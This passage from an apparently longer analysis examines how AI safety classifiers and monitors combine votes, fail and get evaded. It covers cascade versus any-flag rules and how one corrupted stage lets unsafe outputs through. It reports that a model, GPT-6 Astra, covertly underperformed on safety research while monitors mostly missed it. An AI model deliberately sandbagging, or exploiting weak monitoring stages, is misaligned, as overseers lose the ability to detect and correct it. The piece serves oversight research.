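Anthropic has described two generations of the classifiers that guard its models, and they use opposite voting rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents the first, in which one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the reply as the model generates it. Either can stop the exchange, so m = 1. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. On real traffic, they raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points.

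*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 version, uses a cascade in which classifiers that need little compute screen every exchange and send only the suspicious ones to a second stage that needs more. Within a stage, the system also averages the score of a probe on the model's activations with that of a separate classifier. It refuses 0.05% of production traffic. At that rate, the gateway in the earlier example would refuse five of its 10,000 daily outputs. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system.

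In a cascade, an unsafe output passes if either stage misses it. Suppose the first stage misses 1% of unsafe outputs and flags 10% of safe ones, and the second misses 2% of unsafe outputs and flags 1% of the safe ones that reach it. These are the results under each rule:

| Rule | Unsafe outputs that pass | Safe outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either monitor can block | At most 1% | At least 10% |
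| Cascade, where both must flag | At most 3% | 0.1% |

Of the cascade and the any-flag rule, only the cascade is practical when almost all traffic is harmless. However, it can't tolerate even one corrupted stage, because an attacker who controls either stage can get any unsafe output approved. Under the any-flag rule, a corrupted monitor could block everything but couldn't get an output approved if the other monitor flagged it.

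Published rates also go out of date. Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards in August 2026, so earlier measurements of their miss rate, the share of dangerous requests that pass, may no longer apply.

### What the theorems need and what developers publish

To apply the bounds from the earlier sections, an outsider would need six quantities. Here is what the oracle operators and Anthropic's two classifier papers provide:

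| Quantity | Price oracles | Anthropic's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of monitors (K) | Chainlink names 31 operators for ether | The papers describe each stage |
| Corruption budget (β) | Up to 10 of 31 in Chainlink's protocol | None |
| Miss rate among unsafe outputs | Pyth estimates how often a feed's price is wrong | 4.4% of synthetic jailbreaks, for the whole 2025 system |
| False-block rate | No direct equivalent | 0.05% of production traffic refused in 2026 |
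| Joint failures | Pyth models shared causes | Combining a probe with a classifier helps, but there is no joint miss rate |
| Audit rate | Not needed, since the next quote serves as a label | Not given |

A miss rate for the whole system is useful because it already includes whatever errors the monitors share, so nobody has to bound those from the individual rates. It leaves out corruption, but a developer could account for that by taking the verdicts from a test it has already run, changing one monitor's votes to "approve" throughout, and counting how many attacks would then pass. Repeating this for each monitor gives the group's miss rate with β = 1 on those attacks, which is 100% for a pure cascade.

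The 1,700 hours of red-teaming don't establish a miss rate. They measure how much effort people spent looking for attacks, and an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it. A miss rate also depends on the mix of attacks in the test, so 4.4% on synthetic jailbreaks doesn't imply the same rate on real attacks.

For some failures, nobody can yet measure a miss rate because single outputs are so hard to label. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when the task looked like capabilities research and about 10% when it looked like safety research.

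Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions, but it fails most tasks anyway, so a poor result on one task is weak evidence. The gap is clear only in the average over many matched tasks. A reviewer who audits one output at a time therefore often can't tell whether to label it unsafe, and class-conditional calibration depends on that label. More monitors wouldn't help if none of them could recognise the behavior. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap, so examples from that model would not have prepared the monitors for its successor.

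In October 2026, METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

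METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A miss rate estimated from the published material alone would probably have been too low.
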